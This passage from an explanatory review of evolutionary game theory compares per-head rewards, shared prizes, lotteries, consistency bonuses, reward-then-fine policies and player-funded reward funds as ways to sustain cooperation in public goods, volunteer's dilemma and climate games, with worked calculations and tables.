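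Suppose groups of 20 need ten volunteers, and c is 12 per cent of the loss. According to the paper's formula, without a prize, a population that starts with fewer than 37 per cent volunteers ends up with none, while one that starts above this level settles at 58 per cent. Any prize larger than c makes it worthwhile to be the only volunteer, so full defection is no longer stable. But a small prize still leaves the population stuck at a low level of volunteering. With a prize of 4c, for example, about 21 per cent volunteer and most groups fail to reach ten volunteers.

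Once the prize exceeds about 4.2c, the low level disappears and volunteering rises to about 62 per cent. A prize of this size is roughly a fifth of the amount needed to reimburse all 20 members. The prize can be temporary, because volunteering falls only to 58 per cent after it ends. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation in a well-mixed population always dies out when the prize ends.

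The same paper finds hysteresis in group size. If the prize grows in proportion to the group while the required number of volunteers stays the same, enlarging the groups can move a population from the low level to the high one. Shrinking the groups again raises the share of volunteers further instead of returning it to the low level.

### A shared prize in a finite population

Cuesta and colleagues study very large populations. The new calculation below applies their prize to Fermi imitation in the earlier donation game with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and a gap g of 1.02. The whole population shares one prize, game payoffs are averaged, and the efficiency a is 1.

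With i cooperators, each earns B/i − g more than a defector. The step ratio therefore changes with i:

T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−β(B/i − g))

Multiplying the 99 ratios adds up the payoff differences, so a lone cooperator and a lone defector are equally likely to take over when

B(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/99) = 99g

The sum in brackets is 5.18 and the right-hand side is 101, so B = 19.5. With this prize, the rare-mutation formula gives a long-run cooperation frequency of 50 per cent. A per-head reward would have to be 1.02 per cooperator to reach the same frequency, or 102 in total when all 100 cooperate. The prize therefore appears to achieve the same level of cooperation for less than a fifth of the money.

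Sharing a fixed prize among all cooperators does not produce a real saving. With a prize of 19.5, cooperators earn more than defectors when there are 19 or fewer cooperators, and less when there are 20 or more. The population moves towards 19 cooperators from either side and stays near that number.

| Prize B | Long-run cooperation by the formula (β = 1) | Cooperators around whom the population settles |
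|---|---|---|
| 18.6 | 1% | 18 |
| 19.5 | 50% | 19 |
| 20.4 | 99% | 20 |
| 50 | Practically 100% | 49 |

According to the formula, raising the prize from 18.6 to 20.4 turns a population of defectors into one of cooperators, but the actual number of cooperators would rise by only about two.

The formula goes wrong because it assumes that each mutant's strategy takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears, a condition that *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* states. At β = 1 and B = 19.5, a lone mutant of either type takes over with probability 0.36, but the population first spends about 4 × 10²³ steps near 19 cooperators. Even with a prize of 50, which strongly favours full cooperation over full defection, reaching full cooperation takes about 3.5 billion steps.

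The mixture does not last as long under weaker selection. At β = 0.1 and B = 19.5, a population with 19 cooperators becomes uniform after roughly 90,000 steps. If one step in 10,000 produces a mutant, about nine mutants appear in that time, so the formula still fails. The formula is reliable only if mutants are much rarer than one in 90,000 steps.

The assumption remains common in models where the payoff gap varies. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) uses it for games in which the return on contributions depends on how many players cooperate. Under the assumption, only the return at full cooperation affects the long-run frequency. As with the prize, this result does not reveal whether a mixture can last. A simple way to check is to calculate the payoff difference at every number of cooperators. If it changes from positive to negative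 as cooperators increase, the population may stay mixed for a very long time.

### The bill compared with a per-head reward

To keep everyone cooperating, a shared prize must give each cooperator as much as a per-head reward would. In the group model, s = 1 gives each cooperator (n − 1)(T − R), exactly what a defector would gain. In the finite population of 100, cooperators stay ahead for every number of cooperators from 1 to 99 only if B exceeds 101, and the per-head reward totals at least 102 once everyone cooperates. Dividing a fixed sum therefore does not lower the total reward needed to maintain full cooperation.

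The two rewards differ more before that point. With ten cooperators, a shared prize of 103 still costs 103, while a per-head reward of 1.03 costs 10.3. The extra money gives the first cooperators a large advantage. At β = 1, a lone cooperator is practically certain to take over with a prize of 103, but does so only 1.6 per cent of the time with a per-head reward of 1.03.

Each cooperator's share of the prize also grows when others defect. If ten of the 100 players defect, each remaining cooperator receives 1.14 instead of 1.03. This growing incentive leaves a lone defector with practically no chance of taking over. With the per-head reward, a lone defector takes over 0.6 per cent of the time and long-run cooperation is only 73 per cent, although both rewards cost 103 at full cooperation. The per-head reward would have to rise to 1.07, at a total cost of 107, to bring long-run cooperation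 to 99 per cent.

A shared prize still sustains some cooperation when the budget is too small to keep everyone cooperating. A prize of 50 keeps about 49 of the 100 players cooperating, but a per-head reward of 0.5 is less than the payoff gap and produces almost no cooperation at β = 1. In the five-player example, a prize of 10 produces nearly half as much cooperation as a prize of 20, and each cooperator costs the institution 4 in both cases. The shared prize stops attracting cooperators once their shares shrink to the gap, whereas a per-head reward produces little cooperation unless the budget can cover the gap for every player.

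Which reward is cheaper to start with depends on the game. In the large-group example with ζ = 0.2, a per-head reward must reach 5 per game before a few cooperators can spread, since that is the cost of cooperating among defectors. If the institution keeps paying 5 until everyone cooperates, its bill per player rises to more than three times the 1.56 that the shared prize requires. If it could observe the level of cooperation and adjust the per-head reward to match, it would need to pay each cooperator only slightly more than 5 − 4x, and its bill would also peak at about 1.56. The shared prize makes this adjustment without anyone monitoring the population, but it costs the full 1.56 from the first cooperator onwards.

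All these comparisons assume that players know or experience what cooperators earn. Cuesta and colleagues attribute much of the dilemma's complexity to players not knowing in advance how large their share will be, whereas a per-head reward is known from the start. Imitators in the model avoid this problem because they look at payoffs others have already received, but a person deciding whether to join a prize scheme would have to guess how many others will join.

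### Where the money comes from

Cuesta and colleagues leave open what happens if the players fund the prize from their own payoffs instead of receiving it from outside, as when a government taxes everyone and subsidises only some. They expect complicated behaviour in this case because the players' choices would affect the size of the prize as well as the number who share it.

An equal fee for every player would leave the results above unchanged. A tax on income is different because its revenue depends on how much people cooperate. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026), in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, study a government that pays bonuses to cooperators out of such a tax. Each player plays four games per round with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose that the tax rate is 40 per cent and that the government identifies cooperators perfectly and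 at no cost. The model's formulas then give the largest bonus it can afford and the smallest that makes cooperators' incomes equal to defectors':

| Share of cooperators | Largest affordable bonus | Bonus needed for equal incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.4 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 |

Total spending per player rises from 3.4 in the first row to 8 in the last because cooperation raises incomes. The bonus still falls because ten times as many players share the money. At this tax rate, the budget is just large enough for full cooperation.

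The players in this model never all cooperate. They choose between cooperating and defecting by the log-linear rule rather than by copying one another, so some of them defect even when cooperating pays more. With β = 1 and the government spending all it can, cooperation settles at about 84 per cent. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that full cooperation is impossible, but this follows from the choice rule and would hold even with unlimited money. Players who imitated one another could all end up cooperating under the same incomes.

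Their model also has players compare incomes before tax. If they compared incomes after the 40 per cent tax, every difference would shrink by 40 per cent, which has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.6. Cooperation would then settle at about 79 per cent. Unlike an equal fee, a proportional tax therefore weakens the incentive it funds.

Errors and other expenses reduce the available bonus further. If the government misidentifies one player in ten, it pays some defectors and misses some cooperators, and cooperation falls from 84 to about 76 per cent. Defectors may also cause damage that the government has to repair. If repairs cost 2 per defector, a population without cooperators pays only 1.6 per player in tax, so nothing is left for bonuses. The government can then fund bonuses only if enough players already cooperate.

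## Prizes that depend on chance, consistency or the level of cooperation

Per-head rewards and shared prizes go to every cooperator every time. An institution can instead choose winners at random, reward only those who cooperate in every round, or switch from rewards to fines once enough players cooperate.

### Lotteries

Suppose each cooperator has a one-in-ten chance of winning 10 instead of a certain reward of 1. The average reward is the same, so the lottery matters only to players who compare realised payoffs, the amounts they actually received. The following new calculation applies the Fermi rule to such players, with β = 1 and luck affecting only the reward.

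| Cooperator's payoff before the reward | Reward | Chance that a defector copies the cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 less than the defector's | 1 for certain | 50% |
| 1 less than the defector's | 10 with probability 1/10 | 34% |
| 3 less than the defector's | 0.2 for certain | 5.7% |
| 3 less than the defector's | 2 with probability 1/10 | 7.0% |

In the second row, nine cooperators in ten win nothing, and a defector copies each of them with probability 0.27. The tenth wins the prize, is 9 ahead of the defector and is almost certain to be copied. The average copying probability is 0.34. Most of the prize has little effect, because a lead of 3 would already give a copying probability of 0.95. In the last row, the prize moves the winner from 3 behind to 1 behind. The Fermi curve gets steeper over that range, so a small chance of a larger prize raises the average copying probability more than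 a guaranteed reward of 0.2.

Cooperators who look at defectors switch with the remaining probability, 66 per cent in the second row. Cooperation therefore declines under the lottery, even though cooperators and defectors earn the same on average. With 11 players and rare mutations, the long-run cooperation frequency is 50 per cent with the certain reward and 0.14 per cent with the lottery.

A larger prize cannot repair this. Even if every winner were certain to attract imitators, the losers would still drive players towards defection. Cooperators can gain ground only if the chance of winning exceeds

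(1 − exp(−βg))/2

where g is the payoff gap. For g = 1 and β = 1 this is 32 per cent, and as β grows it approaches one half. The next table shows the average payment per cooperator at which cooperation neither grows nor shrinks, for a gap of 1 and an efficiency of 1.

| Chance of winning | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | No prize is enough | No prize is enough |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.08 | No prize is enough |
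| 60% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 100% (certain reward) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Prizes that cooperators are unlikely to win work poorly, but a lottery that most cooperators win can pay out less on average than a certain reward. When β is high, players nearly always copy whoever earned more, so the prize only needs to make a majority of cooperators earn slightly more than defectors. At β = 10, a 60 per cent chance of winning 1.16 achieves this with an average payout of 0.70 per cooperator.

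When there are many cooperators, each has only a small chance of winning a lottery with a single prize. In the earlier example with 100 players and β = 1, a prize of 50 shared equally keeps about 49 of them cooperating. If one cooperator wins the whole prize, the number of cooperators tends to fall whenever it exceeds three, however large the prize. This calculation assumes that players are as likely to look at a loser as at a winner, which may not hold if the lottery advertises its winners.

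All of these differences come from the shape of the copying rule. Fontanari shows that the replicator equation holds under proportional copying even when players compare realised payoffs. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, likewise find that under a linear rule, variation in payoffs among players with the same strategy has no effect in an infinite population. Under such a rule, a lottery and a certain reward with the same average would move cooperation in the same direction. A huge prize might still slow imitation, because Fontanari's rule divides each payoff difference by the largest one possible.

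Luck in the game itself has a related effect. In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) let the number of games vary at random from player to player, so two players with the same strategy can earn different amounts. They found that this lowers the intensity of selection, or equivalently raises its temperature. For example, suppose a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector on average, and luck adds 3 to this difference or subtracts 3 from it with equal probability. At β = 1, the defector then copies the cooperator with probability 0.45 instead of 0.27, as if β had fallen to 0.2.

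This kind of luck is symmetric, so it weakens selection without reversing it. A long-shot lottery produces many small losses and a few large wins, and this asymmetry can turn a tie into a clear advantage for defectors. If players compared average payoffs, no change in β could turn a tie into an advantage.

The differences disappear under weak selection, as the column for β = 0.1 suggests. Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, proved that basing each player's payoff on a single game is then equivalent to averaging over the whole population, but that fixation probabilities differ under strong selection. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) also shows that fixed payoffs can replace random ones when selection is weak. On networks, chance may even help cooperators. *Games on graphs* (2013) reports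 simulations in which cooperation was generally higher when players earned their payoff from one random neighbour than when they earned the average over all neighbours.

Chance can also decide whether one player rewards another. In the spatial prisoner's dilemma of *Cooperation evolves by the payoff-difference-based probabilistic reward* (Ohdaira, 2021), a player is more likely to reward a cooperator when their payoffs differ more. Cooperation evolved in most of the cases studied.

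### Bonuses for cooperating every time

An employer may pay a bonus for a full year without absence, and nothing for a year with one missed day. *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2023) studies bonuses of this kind in a public goods game with a threshold. A group of n players plays m rounds. In each round, everyone receives b if at least k members cooperate, and each cooperator gives up c. A player's strategy is the probability p of cooperating in any round.

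They track how this probability changes using adaptive dynamics instead of the Fermi rule. According to *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, the method usually assumes a large, well-mixed population in which players with higher average payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and offspring inherit the parent's trait with an occasional small change. Glaubitz and Fu interpret the spread of a strategy as imitation. They start with a population in which everyone uses the same p, and ask whether a mutant with a slightly different p would get a higher payoff. The population's p moves in the direction that raises the mutant's payoff, until small changes in p no longer affect that payoff to first order.

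At such a resting point, the usual p may be the best response to the population, and then everyone stays there. It may instead be the worst response, so that mutants with a higher or lower p earn more than the majority. The population then splits into two groups whose values of p move apart, a process called evolutionary branching.

Suppose that everyone else cooperates with probability q, and let P(q) be the chance that exactly k − 1 of the other members cooperate, so that one more cooperator secures the benefit. A player's payoff per round is then

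(a part that does not depend on p) + p(bP(q) − c) + Ap^m

Here A is the bonus for cooperating in all m rounds, and p^m is the chance of earning it. The rest of the formula covers a single round, so A is also an amount per round. Without the bonus, the payoff is linear in p. Once the population reaches a point where its slope is zero, every strategy earns the same payoff.

With a bonus for a perfect record of cooperation, players who always or never cooperate can earn more than those who cooperate some of the time. One of Glaubitz and Fu's simulations uses groups of six that need three cooperators, with b = 6, c = 1 and five rounds. Without a bonus, their formulas give a threshold of 17 per cent. A population that cooperates less often than this stops cooperating, and one that cooperates more often settles at 66 per cent. A bonus of 0.1 raises the settled level to 68 per cent. A player who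 never cooperates then earns about 0.06 more per round than the typical player, and one who always cooperates earns about 0.05 more, because the typical player cooperates in most rounds but rarely earns the bonus. The population therefore splits into volunteers and free-riders.

The split changes who cooperates but hardly affects the average level of cooperation, because the two groups earn the same when about 68 per cent of players are volunteers. The institution pays far more, however, because 68 per cent of players now collect the bonus for cooperating in all five rounds, whereas before the split a player did so only 15 per cent of the time.

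Larger bonuses can bring about full cooperation. Glaubitz and Fu find that it becomes stable once the bonus A exceeds c/m, which is 0.2 in this example. Even then, a population past the lower threshold does not always reach full cooperation, although they say it does. With a bonus of 0.3, the population still stops at 75 per cent and splits there. With a bonus of 0.4, it reaches full cooperation.

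Even then, full cooperation is stable only against small changes in behaviour. If everyone else always cooperates, a player who cooperates slightly less often risks the bonus and saves little, but a player who stops cooperating saves 1 per round and gives up only 0.4. Adaptive dynamics excludes this option because mutants stay close to the strategy they came from. In the simulations, a typical mutation changed p by 0.075, but a mutant would do better than the others only if it cooperated less than about 64 per cent of the time. If a complete free-rider did appear, Fermi imitators would tend to copy it. The bonus would have to cover the full cost c to prevent this.

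### Why fines for free-riding do not split the population

Glaubitz and Fu also consider a fine S for players who never cooperate, which lowers the payoff by S(1 − p)^m. The fine makes the payoff curve concave, so the level of cooperation at which the population settles becomes the best response to itself, and the population does not split into groups that cooperate at different levels.

The fine is much better than the bonus at getting cooperation started. When cooperation is rare, almost every player risks the fine and can avoid it by cooperating once, but few come close to earning the bonus. In the example, a fine of 0.3 removes the 17 per cent threshold, and cooperation rises from zero to 67 per cent. A bonus of 0.4 leaves the threshold almost unchanged, because a player who cooperates 17 per cent of the time has a perfect record in only about one game in 7,000.

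Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* announced the journal version of the work, published in PNAS in 2026. The title's claim holds for a population that already cooperates and receives a large enough bonus, but not for one in which hardly anyone cooperates. Fu told the university that the next step is a study with real people, and that nobody can judge whether the rewards are worth their cost without knowing the value of cooperation.

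### Which bonuses cause a split

A bonus need not be all or nothing to divide the population. With two rounds, let a player receive a₀, a₁ or a₂ for cooperating zero, one or two times. A split requires

a₀ + a₂ > 2a₁

so the second act of cooperation must add more than the first. Payments of 0, 1 and 3 meet this condition and payments of 0, 2 and 3 do not. The same holds for longer games: the schedule has to be convex, with payments that rise faster and faster as the number of cooperative rounds grows. A fixed payment for each act of cooperation, like the per-head reward, adds a straight line to the payoff and causes no split. There is no split either if the group needs all its members to cooperate, because the population then moves to full cooperation or full defection and never settles in between.

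The division into volunteers and free-riders depends on players having only one probability to adjust. Glaubitz and Fu tested a two-round game in which a player can have three: one for the first round, one for the second round after cooperating, and one for the second round after defecting. The population moves towards a strategy of choosing at random in the first round and repeating that choice in the second. It then splits into volunteers and free-riders, but one group soon disappears, the population returns to the earlier strategy, and the cycle repeats.

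This is probably because a player who makes one choice and sticks to it is already consistent within each game. Such players collect the bonus as often as a corresponding mixture of volunteers and free-riders, so the advantage of specialising disappears. The division lasts if behaviour in the two rounds is correlated, for instance because people have a general tendency to cooperate.

In another extension, the bonus is taken from the group's own benefit, and players also differ in how much of that benefit they would redistribute to consistent cooperators. After the population splits into volunteers and free-riders, the volunteers come to favour more redistribution and the free-riders come to favour none. If there is no upper limit on redistribution, the free-riders die out. The amount redistributed then drifts at random until it is low enough for free-riders to return.

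### Rewarding first and fining later

Glaubitz and Fu fix the amount that each player receives or loses. When an institution has a fixed budget instead, the pattern is reversed, and rewards are good at starting cooperation while fines are good at maintaining it. Chen and colleagues cite Pamela Oliver's example of an arts fund that needs donations from only 5 per cent of the population. The fund can print the donors' names in a programme, but punishing the other 95 per cent would be wasteful.

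In their model, the institution can divide its budget B for each group among the cooperators or use it to fine the defectors, who share the fine equally. If a share x of the population cooperates, rewards raise a cooperator's expected payoff, as with the shared prize, by

aB(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)/(nx)

and fines, with efficiency â, lower a defector's expected payoff by

âB(1 − xⁿ)/(n(1 − x))

The second expression is the first with cooperators and defectors exchanged. The table gives both expressions for groups of five, with B and both efficiencies equal to 1.

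| Share of cooperators | Rewards: gain per cooperator | Fines: loss per defector |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Almost 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the institution should spend its whole budget on rewards up to a certain level of cooperation and on fines above it. Splitting the budget is never better, because its effect is a weighted average of the effects of spending everything on rewards and everything on fines, which can't exceed the larger of the two. If rewards and fines are equally efficient, the switch comes at 50 per cent cooperation, as in the hybrid scheme of Duong and colleagues. If fines are 1.5 times as efficient, it comes at about 38 per cent. The budget and the multiplication factor r don't affect when the switch comes.

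In the earlier public goods game with r = 2 and c = 1, a player gains 0.6 by not contributing. Rewards alone guarantee full cooperation only if they still outweigh this gain when everyone cooperates and shares the budget, which requires a budget B > 3. Fines alone need the same budget to start cooperation among defectors. A policy that switches from rewards to fines is weakest when half the players cooperate. Each unit of budget then has an effect of 0.39, so a budget of 1.55 is enough. As groups grow, the budget this policy needs approaches half of what rewards or fines alone require.

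A budget of 1 is too small for that, but the policy still does better overall than rewards or fines alone. Rewards alone lead to 26 per cent cooperation from any starting point. Fines alone sustain full cooperation if more than 74 per cent cooperate at the start, and otherwise cooperation dies out. With the switch, a population that starts with few cooperators settles at 26 per cent cooperation, and one that starts above 74 per cent reaches full cooperation.

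Chen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a lattice, each playing with four neighbours and copying them by the Fermi rule with β = 10. The institution measured cooperation in each neighbourhood separately. With a single initial cooperator and a budget of 1.1 per group, rewards alone produced scattered clusters of cooperators with defectors among them. The switching policy began the same way, but once a neighbourhood passed the threshold, fines removed the remaining defectors there. Solid clusters of cooperators then spread across the whole lattice, although the same budget would not have been enough in a well-mixed population.

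Switching from rewards to fines also makes cooperation much cheaper to maintain. If a single defector appears among cooperators, an institution that only rewards has to keep paying nearly everyone until the defector is gone. In the simulations, this cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as fining the defector. The policy kept its advantages when players or the institution made errors, when groups were of other sizes, and when players used proportional imitation. It worked better with information about local cooperation than with information about the whole population.

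### A climate dilemma

The public goods game in these simulations always favours defection when there are no incentives. Climate agreements may be different, because a country's contribution can be decisive when a group is close to its target. In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) apply the same policies to the collective-risk game introduced earlier, keeping the endowment of 1 and contribution of 0.1 but using groups of ten.

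One of their examples requires five cooperators and has a risk of 0.5, so members of a group that falls short lose everything half the time. The table shows what their payoff formulas imply for a very large population with equally efficient rewards and fines.

| Budget per group | Policy | Threshold | Settled level above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 33% | 56% |
| 0.1 | Rewards | 26% | 60% |
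| 0.1 | Fines | 30% | 62% |
| 0.2 | Rewards | None | 63% |
| 0.2 | Fines | 28% | 71%, or 100% from a start above 81% |

Below the threshold, cooperation dies out. A reward budget of 0.2 removes the threshold, because the first cooperator in a group receives the whole 0.2 and pays only 0.1. The same amount spent on fines lowers the threshold only slightly but supports more cooperation in populations that get past it.

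Góis and colleagues simulated a finite population of 50 players who use the Fermi rule with β = 5 and choose at random in 1 per cent of updates. The population spent most of its time at intermediate levels of cooperation with rewards, but with fines it was usually near one of the extremes, more often full defection. Góis and colleagues judged each policy by how often groups reached their target in the long run. Rewards did better than fines when the risk was low, since players then have little reason of their own to contribute, while fines did slightly better when the risk was high.

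Switching from rewards to fines did best overall. When rewards and fines were equally efficient, the best switching point was again 50 per cent, whatever the risk or the target, because neither affects how thinly the budget is spread. The benefit of switching depended heavily on how hard the problem was. Switching was barely better than using rewards throughout if groups needed only three cooperators out of ten. When they needed seven and the risk was low, neither rewards nor fines alone were enough.

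An institution that does not know exactly how many players cooperate may switch at the wrong time. With a target of three and a low risk, Góis and colleagues found that switching too late did much less harm than switching too early. A late switch leaves more defectors than necessary, whereas an early one can remove the rewards before cooperation is established. At high risk, switching early was slightly better.

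They see the strong performance of rewards as good news for climate policy, because international agreements have hardly any means of enforcing penalties. However, their model assumes that the budget already exists, while countries would have to decide whether to contribute to it.

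## Rewards paid for by the players

An outside institution can keep paying rewards whatever happens in the population. If the players pay for the rewards themselves, rewarding is a strategy like any other, and it disappears if players who do not reward earn more.

### Three strategies that replace one another

Sasaki and Unemi (2011), in *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*, studied a public goods game in which players can pay into a reward fund. Sasaki and Uchida use the same three strategies: defectors, plain cooperators and rewarders. Contributing to the public good costs c. Rewarders also pay c′ into the fund, which grows by a factor r′ before all contributors share it. If each member gets V from the public good, the payoffs in a group with m contributors, i of them rewarders, are as follows.

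| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defector | V |
| Plain cooperator | V − c + c′r′i/m |
| Rewarder | V − c + c′r′i/m − c′ |

Sasaki and Uchida's example has groups of five, with c = 0.1, c′ = 0.1 and r′ = 2.5. We assume for now that V is the same whatever a player does, so contributing to the public good only lowers the player's payoff.

A lone rewarder among defectors pays 0.2 and, as the only contributor in its group, receives the whole fund of 0.25, so it earns 0.05 more than the defectors. Each additional rewarder adds 0.25 to the fund and takes 0.25 out, so the advantage stays at 0.05 and rewarders take over.

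A plain cooperator among rewarders avoids the payment of 0.1. This makes its group's fund 0.25 smaller, but its own share falls by only a fifth of that, or 0.05. It therefore earns 0.05 more than it would as a rewarder, and plain cooperators replace the rewarders. As these second-order free-riders spread, the fund disappears.

Without a fund, contributing costs 0.1 and brings no reward. Defectors take over from the plain cooperators, and the cycle can start again.

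Suppose all three strategies are present, and let w be the share of contributors to the public good who also reward. Each rewarder's payment adds c′(r′ − 1) = 0.15 to the contributors' combined payoff, so contributors gain an average of 0.15w each from rewards. They lose 0.1 each by contributing, so their average payoff is higher than the defectors' when w exceeds two thirds.

Rewarders earn more than plain cooperators when contributors are scarce, because a rewarder gets back c′r′/m of its own payment. This is 0.25 if it is the only contributor in the group, 0.125 if there are two and 0.083 if there are three. In randomly formed groups of five, rewarders earn more when x is below 48 per cent and less when x is above it.

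The three strategies earn the same when 52 per cent of players are defectors, 32 per cent rewarders and 16 per cent plain cooperators. Sasaki and Uchida show that under the replicator equation the population circles this balance point in a closed loop, so no strategy dies out. The Fermi rule has the same balance point, but the loops may not close exactly.

### The return that a fund needs

Rewarders can spread among defectors if

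c′(r′ − 1) > c

The left-hand side is the lone rewarder's profit from the fund, which must cover the cost of contributing to the public good. If c′ = c, the fund must more than double the money paid into it. At r′ = 1.5, each rewarder would have to pay in more than 0.2.

This requirement is much stricter than the one an outside institution faces. The factor r′, which Sasaki and Uchida call an interest rate, plays the same role as the reward efficiency a, and an institution with an efficiency below 1 can still make cooperation advantageous by spending more. Players who finance a fund themselves cannot do this, because a fund that returns less than they put in leaves them worse off however much they contribute.

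The free-rider problem also has an upper limit. If r′ is larger than the group size n, a rewarder gets back more than it paid even when everyone contributes, and plain cooperators never have the advantage.

The condition also depends on rewarders sharing in their own fund. A lone rewarder among defectors profits only because it gets back more than it put into the fund. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, where defectors can also reward one another, rules out this self-reward by requiring at least two group members to support a fund before it pays out. A lone rewarder among defectors then bears the cost of the public good and receives no reward.

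### The cycle in a finite population

*Public goods games with reward in finite populations* (Forsyth and Hauert, 2011) studies the problem in populations where chance matters. The new calculation below applies the Fermi rule to Sasaki and Uchida's fund with 100 players, β = 1 and very rare mutations. V again does not depend on what a player does, and a mutant is equally likely to adopt either of the other two strategies.

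| Mutant | Population | Chance of taking over | Chance in the reverse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarder | Defectors | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| Plain cooperator | Rewarders | 5.1% | 0.03% |
| Defector | Plain cooperators | 9.5% | 0.0005% |

A mutant with no advantage would take over the population 1 per cent of the time. The population therefore nearly always moves round the cycle in the same direction. It spends 40 per cent of the time with everyone defecting, 39 per cent with everyone rewarding and 21 per cent with everyone cooperating without rewards. Cooperation without rewards is the shortest phase because defectors invade it with twice the advantage that invaders have in the other two phases.

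In total, the population contributes to the public good about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.005 per cent without rewarders. Rewarding therefore makes cooperation common, although rewarders always lose to plain cooperators in the end. At β = 10, the total is almost the same, at 61 per cent.

The condition on the fund is also less strict in a finite population. At r′ = 1.9, a rewarder earns 0.01 less than a defector, so rewarders could not spread in a very large population. Among 100 players at β = 1, they still take over from defectors by chance 0.6 per cent of the time, and the population contributes 11 per cent of the time.

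### When the public good needs enough contributors

Sasaki and Uchida focus mainly on public goods that require at least k contributors. Each group member receives 1 if at least k members contribute and 1 − p if fewer do. The loss p represents the risk of collective failure. As in the volunteer's dilemma, a contribution now changes V if it brings the number of contributors to k.

Without a fund, such a game can trap a population in defection. If groups of five need three contributors and p = 0.5, contributors earn more than defectors only when between 24 and 76 per cent of the population contributes. Cooperation dies out if it starts below 24 per cent; otherwise the population settles at 76 per cent. If all five must contribute, cooperation becomes universal, but only if more than 67 per cent of the population contributes at the start. These figures and those in the table follow from the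 paper's payoffs, with the same c, c′ and r′ as before.

| Contributors needed | Loss p | Without a fund | With a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Below 0.27 | Cooperation dies out | Endless cycles |
| 3 of 5 | 0.5 | 0% or 76%, depending on the start | 76% from almost any start |
| 5 of 5 | Below 0.1 | Cooperation dies out | Endless cycles |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 0% or 100%, depending on the start | 100% from almost any start |

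The fund lets the population escape defection in the second and fourth rows because the condition c′(r′ − 1) > c does not depend on the threshold. A single rewarder among defectors profits even though its group falls far short of k. Rewarders spread, plain cooperators replace them, and the fund collapses as before, but the population is already above the threshold when the fund disappears. Defectors can then invade only until the share of contributors falls to 76 per cent, or not at all if every group member must contribute.

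The second-order free-riders thus complete the transition. Sasaki and Uchida contrast this with earlier models, which treated second-order free-riding as a problem to suppress. Their fund works like the temporary prize in the volunteer's dilemma, except that nobody has to decide when to start or stop it. If a shock later returns the population to defection, a single new rewarder is enough to repeat the process.

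When p is small, the public good cannot sustain itself once the fund is gone, and the cycle continues. Its form depends on k, the number of contributors a group needs. If three must contribute, the population can settle into a regular cycle in which all three strategies persist. If all five members must contribute, each cycle brings the population closer to uniform defection, uniform rewarding and uniform cooperation, and it stays near each state longer than in the previous cycle.

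Rewarders can persist if the fund multiplies contributions by a large enough factor. When r′ = 2.5 and 76 per cent of players cooperate, a rewarder pays in 0.1 and gets back 0.066 on average. If the fund quadrupled the money instead, the rewarder would get back 0.105 and could invade the mixture of defectors and plain cooperators. The payoff formulas then give a stable population of 20 per cent defectors, 74 per cent plain cooperators and 6 per cent rewarders.

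Everyone in this model has to play the game. Sasaki and Uchida defend this by pointing to energy and the environment, which people cannot opt out of. The assumed return on the fund is harder to defend in such cases, because a voluntary climate fund does not usually pay its founders 2.5 times what they put in.

### Rewards from one player to another

Players pay for many rewards directly, without a fund. In *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001), two players each decide whether to give the other a gift, as in the donation game. Anyone who receives a gift can then reward the giver. In the paper's example, a gift costs 1 and is worth 3, and a reward costs 1 and is worth 2. Two players who both give and reward earn 3 each, while two who do neither earn nothing.

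Each player either gives or doesn't, and either rewards gifts or doesn't, so there are four strategies. If everyone rewards, giving earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, so giving spreads. If everyone gives, players who don't reward gifts save 1 each time, so rewarding declines. Once few players reward, giving no longer earns back its cost, and it stops too.

The cycle breaks at that point because a giver among players who neither give nor reward loses 1. Being willing to reward does not help it, since nobody gives it anything to reward, and unlike the founder of a fund, it cannot benefit from its own reward. Players who would reward a gift but never give one earn exactly as much as complete defectors, so their share can only drift at random. Giving would become profitable if more than half the population were willing to reward. But whenever a few givers appear, players who do not reward earn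 more than those who do, so the share willing to reward falls further below that level. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that the population ends up near complete defection.

De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public good games with incentives*, show that a simplified trust game has the same structure. One player can give money to the other, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient can return part of it. Selection removes the habit of returning money, and with it the habit of giving.

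### What reputation repairs

In the anonymous game, a player gains nothing by rewarding a gift, because the partner has already given it. Sigmund and colleagues make rewarding valuable by introducing reputation through two small probabilities. With probability ν, a player who normally gives nothing learns that the partner is a rewarder and gives. With probability μ, a player who normally gives learns that the partner does not reward and holds back.

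The first of these restarts the cycle. If ν is above zero, a rewarder among defectors occasionally receives a gift worth 3 and gives up 1 to reward the giver, while other defectors get nothing. Willingness to reward therefore spreads even where nobody normally gives. The paper's text states the opposite direction for this step, but its payoffs and the cycle it describes require this one. Players then start giving, stop rewarding, and finally stop giving.

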